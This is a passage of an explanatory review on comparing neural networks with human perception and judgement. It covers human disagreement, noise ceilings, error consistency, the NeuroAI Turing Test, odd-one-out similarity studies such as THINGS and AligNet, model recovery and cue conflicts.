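The model that matches the spread agrees with a random person $0.6 \cdot 0.6 + 0.4 \cdot 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time, about as often as two people agree with each other. The majority model agrees with people more often, but it assigns zero probability to the answer that 40 of them give, so its divergence from the human answers is infinite. Which model looks most human therefore depends on the measure.

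A model that matches the spread of human answers is still unlike any individual, because it may label the dress blue on one trial and white on the next. Ying and colleagues point out that averaging everyone's answers about the dress suggests great uncertainty, even though each person is quite sure. They would prefer a model that can answer consistently as a particular person would. The spread would then come from simulating many people.

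A blurred photograph might also split people 60 to 40, but in this case because each person is unsure what it shows. One answer per person can't distinguish this from the dress, so the researcher has to show people the picture again or ask how confident they are. An unclear question can produce the same split if people interpret it differently, and then the disagreement is weak evidence of how they see the picture.

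Whether a model should match one person or the spread of answers across a group depends on its purpose. A model meant to predict one radiologist's mistakes should match that radiologist, while one meant to stand in for survey participants should match the spread of their answers.

### Official answers and people's answers

Most benchmarks avoid the choice by giving each item one official answer. To find out how well such answers represent people, Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer questions from nine language-model benchmark tasks, producing 2,685 trials. The tasks cover everyday reasoning and social judgement and require no special knowledge.

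Participants answered by moving a slider from 1 to 100, for instance from "definitely not ironic" to "ironic", rather than picking an option, and used a second slider to show their confidence. Where a question had several open-ended options, each option had its own slider. The researchers counted a response as agreeing with the official answer if the slider was on the correct side of the midpoint, or if the official option got the highest rating.

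| Task | Options | Agreement with the official answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 2 or 3 | 88% |
| Beliefs and actions of characters (BigToM) | 2 | 82% |
| Irony | 2 | 73% |
| Reasoning about fantasy worlds | 2 | 73% |
| Dark humour | 2 | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 2 | 72% |
| Everyday social situations (Social IQA) | 3 | 68% |
| Ambiguous stories | 4 | 53% |
| Supportive or unsupportive remarks | 3 | 45% |

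The average over the nine tasks is 69.7%. Ying and colleagues describe the 45% for supportive remarks as below chance, taking chance to be 50%. But the task has three options, so chance is one in three, and people did slightly better than guessing.

People's average agreement with the official answers does not show how much they agree with one another. Suppose the average is 70% on two-option questions. Everyone might give the official answer to the same 70% of questions and the other answer to the rest, in which case people always agree with one another and some of the official answers are probably wrong. Or people might split 70 to 30 on every question, in which case two people agree only 58% of the time on average, and no single answer could represent everyone.

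One remark in the data says that life is good and the listener should try getting one. Its official label is "ironic", but people's ratings clustered at both ends of the scale. In another question, a woman searches a house because she fears a robber is inside. The official explanation is that she was afraid of criminals, but most participants also found the other two explanations likely, one of which was that she wanted to be safe. Many people were confident about ratings in the middle of the scale, so a middling rating doesn't always mean that someone is unsure; they may be certain that a remark is only slightly supportive.

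Ying and colleagues make five recommendations:

1. Compare a supposedly human-like system with answers from real people, and collect enough of them for the results to replicate.
2. Compare the system with the spread of answers across a population, using a measure such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
3. Compare its degrees of belief and uncertainty with those of individuals, which requires sliders or probabilities as well as forced choices.
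4. Base the tasks on a theory of the ability in question, including its parts and the behaviour each part should produce.
5. Use richer tasks that draw out natural behaviour, and keep the ambiguous items that benchmark designers often discard.

Their example for the fourth recommendation is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. Many benchmarks test it only with the Sally-Anne task, in which a child must understand that Sally will look for an object where she left it because she does not know someone moved it. Psychologists have used 220 tasks and measures for theory of mind, and the Sally-Anne task and its answer may have been in language models' training text.

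The main objection is that detailed judgements from many people take time and money to collect. Ying and colleagues accept this, and also that some human biases, such as racial prejudice, are not worth copying.

### Training on the spread of answers

A network can also learn from human disagreement. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected human answers for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. The pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so people disagree about some of them. In all, 2,571 people made 511,400 judgements, an average of 51 per picture.

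Ordinary training uses one correct label per picture. Peterson and colleagues used the full spread of labels instead, and trained networks to reduce the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_c p_{\text{human}}(c)\,\ln p_{\text{model}}(c)$$

where $c$ runs over the categories. Take a picture that 70% of people call a cat and 30% call a dog. A network that gives these categories probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a cross-entropy of 0.61, while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 1.39. With the single label "cat", the values would be 0.36 and 0.01. The single label thus rewards near-certainty on a picture that divides people, and the human labels penalise it.

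The researchers trained eight network designs in both ways. On ordinary CIFAR10 pictures, the human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On less familiar pictures, such as zebras that the network had to classify as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy with the correct labels improved more, falling by 29% on the ordinary pictures and 38% on the unfamiliar ones. The main benefit was that the networks' confidence fell a lot for wrong answers but only slightly for right ones.

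Any labels that spread probability over several categories might have had this effect, so Peterson and colleagues tried other ways of softening the labels, including mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. They also tried giving every picture in a category the same label, the average of people's answers across that category. The networks matched human answers to new pictures best when trained on people's answers to each individual picture, so they had learned something from which pictures divide people.

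Training on human labels gave a limited gain in resistance to adversarial changes. It improved accuracy against a simple one-step attack for five of the eight designs. A stronger attack that repeats the step many times reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with human labels.

These 2019 results concern small networks and tiny pictures. Ying and colleagues cite later studies (Uma et al., 2020; Collins et al., 2023; Sucholutsky et al., 2023) as further evidence that such labels can reveal or reduce fragility in a network's predictions. The problem with the dress also applies here. Peterson and colleagues' labels combine many people's answers, so a network trained on them can't learn whether a 70–30 split comes from hesitation or from two firmly opposed groups.

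### Estimating the human ceiling

Human disagreement also limits how high a model's agreement score can reasonably be. A correlation of 0.5 between a model's ratings and a person's is poor if two people's ratings correlate at 0.9, but if two people's ratings also correlate at 0.5, the model matches a person as well as another person does. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without the *human ceiling*, which is the level of agreement between people on the same items.

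One way to estimate a ceiling is to split the data into halves. A researcher can show each person every item twice and correlate the two sets of answers, which measures how consistent people are with themselves. Alternatively, the researcher can divide the participants into two random groups and correlate the groups' average answers. Each group contains only half the people, so this correlation $r$ underestimates how reliable the full average is. The usual correction, the Spearman-Brown formula, is

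$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

A correlation of 0.6 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.75 for the full average.

Consistency within a person and agreement between people can differ greatly. Someone may see the dress as white every time and still disagree with most other people. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) notes that in brain studies, similarity between individuals is typically lower than the ceiling set by repeated measurements of the same individual, and that papers often relegate the between-individual figure to the supplement. A model can therefore fall well short of the within-person ceiling and still match people as well as they match one another.

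Another method leaves out one person at a time and compares that person's responses with the average of everyone else's. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, use it to estimate the score that a perfectly correct model would get on noisy data. They developed it to compare patterns of brain activity, but it also works for ratings. The result is a lower bound, because an average over a limited number of people still reflects some of their individual quirks. Including the left-out person in the average gives an upper bound, because the average then contains some of the data it has to predict.

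Suppose that half the variation in each person's ratings comes from a component everyone shares and half is that person's own. Any two people then correlate at 0.5. A model that captured the shared component exactly would correlate with each person at $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. With many items, the two bounds would be:

| Participants | Lower bound | Correct model | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
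| 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Adding participants brings the bounds closer together but does not change the correlation between two people, which stays at 0.5. A model that correlates with people at 0.6 is above that ceiling but below another common version of it, so a claim that a model has "reached the human ceiling" is incomplete without a definition of the ceiling.

Published comparisons often show only one of these values. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, for example, reports the leave-one-out value as its noise ceiling. A model could score above that value and still miss part of what people share, because the leave-one-out estimate is too low by design.

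Nili and colleagues recommend looking for a better model if the best one is below the ceiling, and for better data if the best one reaches the ceiling but the ceiling is far below 1. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* adds that a researcher can't reject a model whose score is not significantly below the ceiling, but that the model may still have faults that more data would be needed to reveal.

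### A model above the ceiling

The same thing can happen with error consistency, which measures how much two observers agree, beyond chance, on which items they get right. For example, person A might miss images 1 and 2 out of ten, while person B misses 2 and 3 and a model misses only 2.

| Pair | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.375 |
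| Model and A | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Model and B | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The model agrees with A and with B considerably better than they agree with each other, because it makes the mistake they share and neither of the mistakes that only one of them made. Calling it "as human as a human" would be misleading, though, because a third person who missed images 2 and 4 would have a kappa of only 0.375 with both A and B, which is lower than the model's.

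In this example, a model that misses images 1, 2 and 3 gets the highest possible score. Its kappa with each person is 0.74, about twice the kappa between the two people, yet it is less accurate than either of them. A model can therefore score higher than the agreement between people, which is the score to expect from one more person. A model that scores well above that level differs from people by having too few idiosyncrasies.

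Such a score is still an achievement if the aim is to predict which images people in general find hard. But a model meant to replace a participant in an experiment should score about as well as another participant, and no better.

Current image models do not agree with people more than people agree with each other on the model-vs-human benchmark as a whole. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, report an average kappa of 0.43 between people and 0.38 between people and their best model. They calculated that the best possible set of answers would reach a kappa of 0.674 with people, so a future model could score well above the human value.

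Their explanation is that the benchmark compares a model with every person, but each person only with the others. They illustrate it with one person who is always right and another who is always wrong. A model that is right half the time agrees with each person on half the trials, although the two people never agree with each other. The example shows the effect for raw agreement but not for kappa, which is zero for all three pairs, so the ten images above are a clearer illustration.

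### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather and colleagues turn the comparison between individuals into a formal test. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a machine passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Their NeuroAI Turing Test also requires the machine's internal responses to be indistinguishable from those of a brain, allowing for differences between individual brains.

The researcher first chooses a measure of distance, $\mathcal{M}$, and then computes two sets of distances:

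$$\Delta_{\text{individuals}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

Here $X_i$ is the behaviour or brain activity recorded from individual $i$, and $X_m$ is the corresponding record from the model. The model passes if the two sets of distances do not differ significantly in a statistical test, and if the model's distances are not systematically larger "(or otherwise different)" on a summary such as the mean or median. The researcher can run the test on behaviour alone, one brain area, or both behaviour and the brain.

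The results so far vary by brain area. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals on common data from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, the best models are far below this level. Feather and colleagues conclude that some classic object-recognition data sets are nearly exhausted and that the field needs harder ones. They do not think any model would meet this standard across the whole brain, because models still behave clearly differently from people.

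One objection is that the test is too easy to pass with little data, because it counts the absence of a significant difference as success. With three people, there are three distances between pairs of people and three between the model and each person. A standard two-sided rank test on two groups of three can't produce a p-value below 0.1, so even a terrible model would meet the first condition at the usual 5% level. The result would then depend only on comparing two averages of three numbers each.

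Feather and colleagues accept that many models can pass when data sets are small or noisy, but they attribute this to the data rather than the test. They suggest measuring how similarity between individuals changes as researchers add stimuli, repetitions or recorded neurons. If similarity is still rising, the data set is too small. This check helps researchers plan better experiments, but it doesn't make a pass on a small data set more informative. A stricter version of the test could require positive evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

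The choice of distance $\mathcal{M}$ also matters. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study whose senior author, Kohitij Kar, objects that researchers have mostly tested whether a model can predict brain activity. His team also tested whether brain activity can predict the model's internal responses. A model might predict a brain area well but also have many features that the brain lacks, which only the reverse comparison would reveal. The NeuroAI Turing Test can address this objection if $\mathcal{M}$ measures prediction in both directions, but its definition doesn't require that.

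A further difficulty is that a model resembling an average person can be closer to each individual than individuals are to each other. If distance is one minus kappa, A and B in the ten-image example are 0.625 apart, while the model is only about 0.38 from each. The model passes if the test only rules out distances that are too large, but given enough people and the same pattern, it fails if the test also rules out distances that are too small. The phrase "otherwise different" supports the stricter reading. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that this may happen when a model represents an average brain, and they compare it to the wisdom of crowds.

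For models meant to explain why individuals vary, they suggest a higher standard, that copies of the model should differ from one another as real individuals do. Given the photograph of the dress, some copies would have to classify the dress as blue and others as white, each as consistently as a person does.

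## Agreement in judgements of similarity

Most of the measures described so far compare the names that people and networks give to objects. Naming is a narrow test, because a name records only the highest-ranked category. Two networks can both label a lizard, a lettuce and a dog correctly, even if one represents the lizard as close to the dog and the other represents it as close to the lettuce because of their shared green colour. This difference matters when someone uses the networks for a new purpose, such as sorting pictures into animals and plants.

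Naming also has correct answers, so a network can agree with people on easy pictures just by being right. In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three pictures and chooses the one least like the other two. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that this task has no correct choice and that the answer may vary from person to person. A network can therefore do well only by making the same choices as people.

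### From three pictures to a score

The largest collection of such judgements uses THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of nameable object. Online, 12,340 people gave 4.70 million answers about triplets of photographs, with one photograph representing each kind. The answers cover less than half a percent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets, and almost every triplet covered has an answer from only one person.

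Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, say that having people choose one picture out of three avoids two problems with rating similarity on a numerical scale. People may use the scale differently from one another, and they may not be able to say how similar two things seem to them.

A network can take the test without any training on it. The researcher shows it each picture and records the activity of the units in one of its last layers, which gives a list of numbers, or vector, for each picture. For every pair of pictures $i$ and $j$, the researcher then computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

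$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

The pair with the highest value counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the network's predicted odd one out. *Odd-one-out accuracy* is the share of triplets on which this prediction matches the human choice. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 33.3%.

Suppose a network has only two units, one that responds to green things and one that responds to animals. (Units in real networks rarely respond to just one category.) The lizard produces the vector (2, 1), the lettuce (2, 0) and the dog (0, 1).

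| Pair | Cosine similarity | Odd one out if this pair is the most similar |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and lettuce | 0.89 | Dog |
| Lizard and dog | 0.45 | Lettuce |
| Lettuce and dog | 0 | Lizard |

The network's prediction is the dog. If the person chose the lettuce, the triplet counts against the network.

No network can reach 100%, because people disagree. Most would choose the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but there is no obvious choice among a knife, a table and a candelabra. The researchers who built the collection gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and concluded that no set of predictions could score above about 67.2%. Later papers put this ceiling at 66.7% or 67.8%. The ceiling is the score for always giving the most popular answer, so it is higher than the rate at which two individual people agree.

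### Reweighting a network's features

Before this collection existed, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) compared networks with human similarity judgements in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*. They assembled six sets of 120 photographs. Five covered a single domain, such as animals or furniture, and the sixth was mixed. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs of photographs from the same set from 0 to 10. Each of the 7,140 pairs in every set received ten ratings.

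The networks' features, meaning the activity of their units, predicted the ratings moderately well. What they lacked was the larger structure of the human judgements, in which the animals fell into clear groups that formed a family tree. The researchers suspected that the networks might have the right features but give them the wrong importance, so they assigned a weight $w_k$ to each feature and fitted the weights to the human ratings:

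$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk}$$

where $f_{ik}$ is the value of feature $k$ for picture $i$. In the lizard example, a weight of 0.25 for greenness and 2 for animals gives a similarity of 1 between lizard and lettuce, 2 between lizard and dog, and 0 between lettuce and dog. The predicted odd one out is now the lettuce.

VGG, a convolutional network, matched people best. These are the shares of the variation in the ratings that it explained:

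| Pictures | Original features | Reweighted | Reweighted, tested on new pictures | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Cars | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The high values in the second column come from tests in which only the pairs were new. The researchers had already used the individual pictures, in other pairs, to fit the weights. The third column excludes such pictures, which makes the test stricter. On average, reweighting raised the share from 0.37 to 0.68 in the second column but only to 0.49 in the third, so more than half of the gain in the second column depended on having fitted the same pictures before.

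Weights fitted to one domain also worked badly in others. Weights fitted to animals explained 11% of the variation for fruits and 2% for furniture, less than the original features did. Fitting one set of weights to all six domains worked better, raising the explained share from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues report similar success when they fitted weights to five domains and tested them on the sixth. However, the result for fruits is hard to interpret, because its value of 0.63 is higher than the 0.53 from weights fitted to fruits themselves.

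A second experiment tested whether the reweighted similarities predicted anything besides ratings. A computer sorted new pictures from the same domains into two, three or four groups, using either the original or the reweighted similarities. 1,440 people then learned the groups by trial and error, and they found the groups based on reweighted similarities easier to learn. When the researchers repeated the experiment with older, hand-designed image features, reweighting made the groups harder to learn, so the benefit depended on starting from the networks' features.

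### Data and objective matter more than size

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested many more networks on the odd-one-out task to find out why some agree with people more than others. A network's accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted its agreement with people (the correlation was 0.099), and its number of parameters didn't help predict it either.

They also compared networks that differed in one respect at a time. Copies of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives, the quantities that training optimizes, differed substantially in their agreement with people. Networks with different designs but the same objective agreed with people about equally well, even though their ImageNet accuracies differed a lot. Some of the networks had learned without labels, by being trained to represent two altered versions of the same picture similarly. Those also trained to represent different pictures differently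 agreed with people better than those that were not, although they were less accurate on ImageNet.

The researchers then refitted each network's features to the human choices. They went further than the 2018 study by letting the features mix as well as change in importance. The refitted similarities give a probability for each choice:

$$p(k \text{ is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{ij}} + e^{S_{ik}} + e^{S_{jk}}}$$

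With the reweighted similarities of 1, 2 and 0 from the lizard example, the lettuce has a 0.67 probability of being chosen, the dog 0.24 and the lizard 0.09. Fitting adjusts the features to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The researchers then tested the adjusted features on objects they had not used in the fitting.

After refitting, the best networks scored between 60% and 61.5%, roughly four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. All of them had trained either on pictures with text or on a private Google collection of about three billion images. The picture-and-text networks scored very similarly, although their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubted that more data alone would close the rest of the gap. Networks captured similarities between animals or foods well, but those between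 sports equipment or royal objects poorly, especially if they had trained only on ImageNet.

Here, the ecoset networks agreed with people less than the ImageNet networks did. This conflicts with the earlier finding by Mehrer and colleagues that training on ecoset, whose categories were chosen to reflect everyday life, improved the match with people's arrangements of 92 objects. The 92-object study trained ten copies of each design and so controlled better for chance, but THINGS covers twenty times as many objects. The benefit of everyday categories may therefore be limited to certain objects or ways of measuring similarity.

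### AligNet: passing human judgements from one network to others

Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used existing judgements to adjust one large network, the teacher. They then used the teacher to generate judgements for as many new triplets as they needed. They call the resulting data set AligNet.

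The teacher had to reproduce human uncertainty as well as human choices, but one answer per triplet doesn't show how people's answers would split. The researchers estimated the split with VICE, a statistical model that assigns each of the 1,854 pictures a vector fitted only to people's answers. VICE predicts about 64% of the choices, close to the ceiling, but it works only for pictures that people have already judged. A teacher that learns to match VICE's probabilities can handle any picture. While fitting the teacher, the researchers also penalised large changes to its features, so that pictures it already placed close together would stay that way.

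The teacher scored 61.7% on THINGS and then judged ten million triplets of ImageNet photographs. Because three photographs drawn at random nearly always come from three different categories, the researchers sorted the photographs into 500 clusters using the teacher's features and made each triplet from two photographs in one cluster and one in another. They then trained several student networks further until their probabilities came close to the teacher's.

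To test the students on fresh human data, the team collected a new set of odd-one-out judgements called Levels. Its coarse triplets compare broadly different things, its fine triplets compare things within one category, and its boundary triplets test whether a network can tell where a category ends. These are the percentages of agreement with the majority of participants:

| Triplets | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Human figure |
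|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Boundary | 70.4 to 93.7 | Up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

Scores on the coarse triplets changed most. Before the extra training, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs had scored 36.1%, barely better than guessing. This type of network had placed lizards near some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background, but after the extra training it placed them near other animals. On boundary triplets, the best networks had already scored above the human figure, and their scores changed little.

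Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the networks with the majority answer but used agreement among individuals as the human figure, so scores above that figure do not mean that the students are more human than people.

The student networks' uncertainty also tracked human response times more closely. The researchers measured a network's uncertainty by how close its three pairwise similarities were to one another, and compared it with the time people took to answer. On coarse triplets, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before the transfer and between 0.48 and 0.51 after it. The teacher had learned from estimated choice probabilities, not response times, so this is evidence that the method transferred more than the answers themselves.

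For comparison, the team tested two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did about as well as the better vision networks before the extra training, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the AligNet students. Both models are more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

The extra training that brought the networks closer to human judgements also usually made them more accurate at ordinary recognition tasks. When four networks had to learn new categories from a single labelled example of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases across ten image collections, and one network became 2.7 times as accurate on pictures of pets. All the networks improved on a benchmark where the training and test pictures come from different subgroups of a category, as when a network learns "dog" from some breeds and then has to recognise others. On ImageNet-A,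 a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

### Using similarity to learn

People usually judge similarity to work out what a new thing is or whether they will like it. A network could agree with people about which picture is the odd one out and still be a poor guide to how people learn. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) tested this possibility with two games based on THINGS photographs.

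In the first game, 91 people gave each picture as a gift to one of two dinosaurs and had to learn what each dinosaur liked. For each player, the rule depended on either how metallic the pictured object was, how closely it related to food, or how closely it related to animals. In the second game, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures to collect points, which depended on one of the same three properties. No picture appeared twice, so players couldn't succeed by memorising them.

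The researchers took the features of 86 networks and gave each set to a simple learning program. Before every trial, the program had seen the same earlier pictures and outcomes as the player. Its predictions then served to predict the player's choice, with a score called McFadden's $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choices people made, summed over trials. A score of 0 is no better than guessing. If a model gave a probability of 0.7 to each choice that people made between two options, its score would be $1 - \ln 0.7/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.49$.

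All but one of the networks predicted people's choices better than chance. Versions of CLIP, the network trained on pictures with text, took the top seven places in the first game and the top six in the second. Several of them predicted people's choices better than the properties that defined the rules did. This is possible because players made mistakes while learning, and Demircan and colleagues show trials on which CLIP and people made the same mistakes.

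Larger networks predicted people better here (a correlation of 0.48), contrary to the odd-one-out results. Demircan and colleagues suggest this is because learning demands more than judging similarity. Another possible reason is that the networks differed in many ways besides size, and those trained on more images also predicted people better. The team separated the effect of CLIP's objective from that of the amount of data by comparing networks trained on the same pictures. CLIP's method gave better predictions than one that used the pictures alone, at every network size. But CLIP also learned from captions, so its advantage may come from the extra information in them.

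The study also tested three methods for making networks more human-like, and none consistently improved the predictions. One was gLocal, a forerunner of AligNet that also learned from the THINGS choices. The study did not test AligNet, but the result is a reason for caution about AligNet's gains in agreement, since most of the tests comparing it with human behaviour involve similarity judgements of some kind.

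The correlation between odd-one-out accuracy and success at predicting the players was 0.54 for original features and 0.61 for refitted ones. Even these moderate correlations probably overstate the odd-one-out task's predictive value, because the games used the same photographs as the task and the researchers had derived the three properties from people's odd-one-out choices. For an independent set of similarity ratings, the correlation was only 0.35.

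### When the best fit is the wrong model

Refitting improves predictions but makes it harder to tell which network resembled people beforehand. The two-unit network needed new weights to pick the lettuce as the odd one out, whereas another network might place the lizard beside the dog without any adjustment. After refitting, both give the human answer and score the same on this triplet.

Refitting allows more freedom when it can adjust more values. A network with 768 features needs 768 weights if refitting only changes each feature's importance, but 589,824 if every feature can mix with every other. Testing on new pictures guards against weights that fit only the pictures used to set them. The network that scores best may still not be the right one, because several networks may contain the information needed to imitate people's judgements of new pictures.

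Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often comparing networks by their predictions picks out the wrong one. They fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices and made each network's answers as variable as people's. Each network in turn then generated artificial answers to replace the human ones. All 20 networks, including the one that had generated the answers, started again from their original features and were tested on how well they could predict those answers. Because the researchers knew which network had generated the answers, they could count how often it predicted them best. This check is called *model recovery*.

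With a few thousand training triplets, the right network won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for a random pick. With 100,000 triplets, the size of a typical small experiment according to Avitan and Golan, it won less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million triplets, it won less than 80% of the time, and adding ten more networks to the comparison lowered that figure to about 70%.

The wrong winners followed a pattern. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 often won when another network had generated the answers. Giving all the networks the same number of features, in case those with more had an advantage, did not help. The networks that often lost on their own answers were those whose similarities had changed most when the researchers first fitted them to people. Fitting had moved all the networks towards the same human pattern, and those that started far from it then produced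 answers that other networks could predict better than they could.

Broader conclusions were also unreliable. With all 30 networks and 4.2 million triplets, the winning network had the right type of training objective only 73.7% of the time and the right type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) 70.3% of the time.

This affects some of the 2022 findings more than others. Muttenthaler and colleagues had shown the effect of the training objective on the original features, before refitting could blur the differences. The advantage of large and varied training sets was consistent only after refitting, so it is less secure as a claim about what the networks had learned by themselves. The AligNet results are less affected if they are treated as results about behaviour, because the student networks do give more human-like answers after the extra training. But the networks' scores also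 became much more alike, so the scores are weak evidence of which kind of original training comes closest to human vision.

Avitan and Golan found that without refitting, the networks were easier to tell apart but much worse at predicting people's judgements. A network might have the right features and still need some adjustment, for example because people differ from one another. They suggest testing on pictures chosen to make the networks disagree, limiting how far refitting can go, and building networks that need less of it. They also point out that their simulations were easier than a real experiment because the right answer was always among the candidates, whereas in an experiment with people, none of the candidates is the human visual system.

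### Similarity depends on context

All of these methods give two pictures one fixed similarity, whatever else is in view. But the psychologist Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human judgements of similarity change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities grouped the canoe and the cart as vehicles and chose the dog as the odd one out. A person who saw the three pictures beside one of a deer chose the canoe, because the other two contained animals.

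In their model, the context picture $c$ determines a matrix $A_c$ that changes the importance of the features:

$$s_{ij \mid c} = \tilde{x}_i^{\top} A_c \, \tilde{x}_j$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the refitted vector for picture $i$. The deer raises the weight of whatever the animal pictures share and lowers the weight of what the vehicles share. The researchers tested this on networks with and without AligNet training. An AligNet version of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, predicted 57.7% of human choices with its own features, 59.8% after ordinary refitting, and 68.7% when the similarities could change with the context. The last step added 8.9 percentage points, which is the improvement of about 15% that the paper reports in relative terms.

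Some of this gain follows from how Born and colleagues built their triplets. People in the original experiment saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers combined those two with one of the six rejected pictures and counted the rejected picture as the odd one out, although the participants never chose an odd one out themselves. This meant that the central picture largely determined the answer, and a model that wasn't shown it was at a disadvantage. A model that was shown it could do well by rejecting the picture least like it, without comparing the three with each other. Born and colleagues acknowledge that people may not have found the two chosen pictures especially similar to each other.

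Context probably matters less for the THINGS triplets, where the only context is the three pictures. VICE gives each picture a single fixed vector and still comes within about three points of the ceiling, so similarities that change with context could account for little more. Measuring the effect directly would require showing people the same three pictures alone, beside a deer and beside a boat, and counting how often their choice changes.

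## Same answers from different cues

The similarity experiments used photographs of ordinary objects, in which shape, texture, colour and surroundings usually indicate the same object. If a person recognised animals only by outline and a network only by coat, the two could agree on thousands of photographs and still disagree about a picture that combined one animal's outline with another's coat.

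A cue is any property of a picture that helps an observer decide what it shows. The cues a network uses matter even to someone who cares only about its answers, because they determine whether those answers will match people's when cues conflict.

### The argument from correlated cues

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that benchmarks can't reveal such a difference. Their article appeared in 2023 with 29 commentaries. The argument has four steps:

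1. In natural pictures many cues are correlated, so each of them says something about the object's category.
2. A network can therefore predict people's answers from cues that people don't use.
3. A benchmark that averages over many kinds of pictures gives one score, and the score doesn't depend on which cue produced the answers.
4. To find out whether a network uses the same cues as people, a researcher has to change one cue and hold the others constant.

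In the example of cows on grass, a network that relied on the grass and an observer who relied on the animal's shape disagreed on only 10 of the 100 photographs.

Experiments with planted cues show that networks can classify images correctly for the wrong reason. Malhotra and colleagues added to photographs single pixels that indicated the category. Networks learned to use the pixel instead of the rest of the photograph, even when people could hardly see it. To test how brain-like such a network could appear, Dujmović and colleagues trained one on photographs in which a patch of pixels marked the category. They compared the distances between its responses to different pictures with the corresponding distances in recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques.

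The result depended on where the researchers had put the patches. When categories that were far apart in the monkeys' brain activity also had patches far apart in the picture, the network scored about as well as networks trained on ImageNet and then on the same photographs without patches. The researchers chose the positions to produce this effect, so the experiment shows only that a network can score highly by using an irrelevant cue, not that the leading networks do so. Bowers and colleagues suspect that networks use texture in ordinary photographs the way this one used the patches.

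Their main example of harmful averaging is Brain-Score. Half of its behavioural score came from the human answers in the model-vs-human benchmark. Each of the benchmark's 17 sets shows how one alteration affects recognition, but Brain-Score averaged the sets and so discarded that information. Its ten highest-ranked models had an error consistency of only 0.17 with people on pictures reduced to their edges.

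High error consistency is harder to achieve with the wrong cues than high accuracy, but both are possible. When an object is small, dark or half hidden, its shape and texture are both hard to see, so two observers who rely on different cues may fail on the same photographs.

### The replies

Many commentators accepted that networks fail many psychological tests but disputed what follows from this. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, argue that no list of failures can refute networks as a class, since a network can in principle carry out any computation. They treat each network as one hypothesis, and networks in general as a language for stating hypotheses.

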